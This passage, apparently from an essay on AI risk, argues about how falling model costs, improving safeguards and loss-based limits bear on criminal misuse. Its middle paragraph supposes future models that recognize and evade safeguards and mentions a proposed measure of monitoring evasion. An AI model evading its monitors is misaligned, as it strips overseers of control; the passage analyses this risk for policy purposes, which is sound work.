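A tool that fails 99 percent of the time is worthless to most employers but could be very useful to a criminal. If the best model stopped improving but the cost of running it fell 13-fold a year, an attacker with a fixed budget could make 13 times as many attempts each year as the year before. That plateau would protect people only if it came before models were good enough to succeed occasionally, or if defenders improved faster than prices fell.

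Someone who expects steady progress can also expect the risk to stay low. Suppose that each year a model's chance of success doubles, but better safeguards halve the share of attempts that get through. If the number of attempts stays the same, so does the number of incidents. Defenders can use new models too, as they did with Mythos Preview, and developers can delay a release until the worst flaws are fixed. This forecast holds only if safeguards keep working on more capable models, including models that can recognize and evade them. The loss curve doesn't test whether they will, but Kaplan's proposed measure of how well models evade monitoring would test it directly.

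People who think the last small gains in loss matter most have the strongest reason to want a limit on loss, but they would also find it hardest to choose one. Without knowing the lowest achievable loss, they can't tell how much avoidable error would remain at a limit of 0.70. A model might reach that limit well before it develops the most dangerous abilities, or after it already has many of them.
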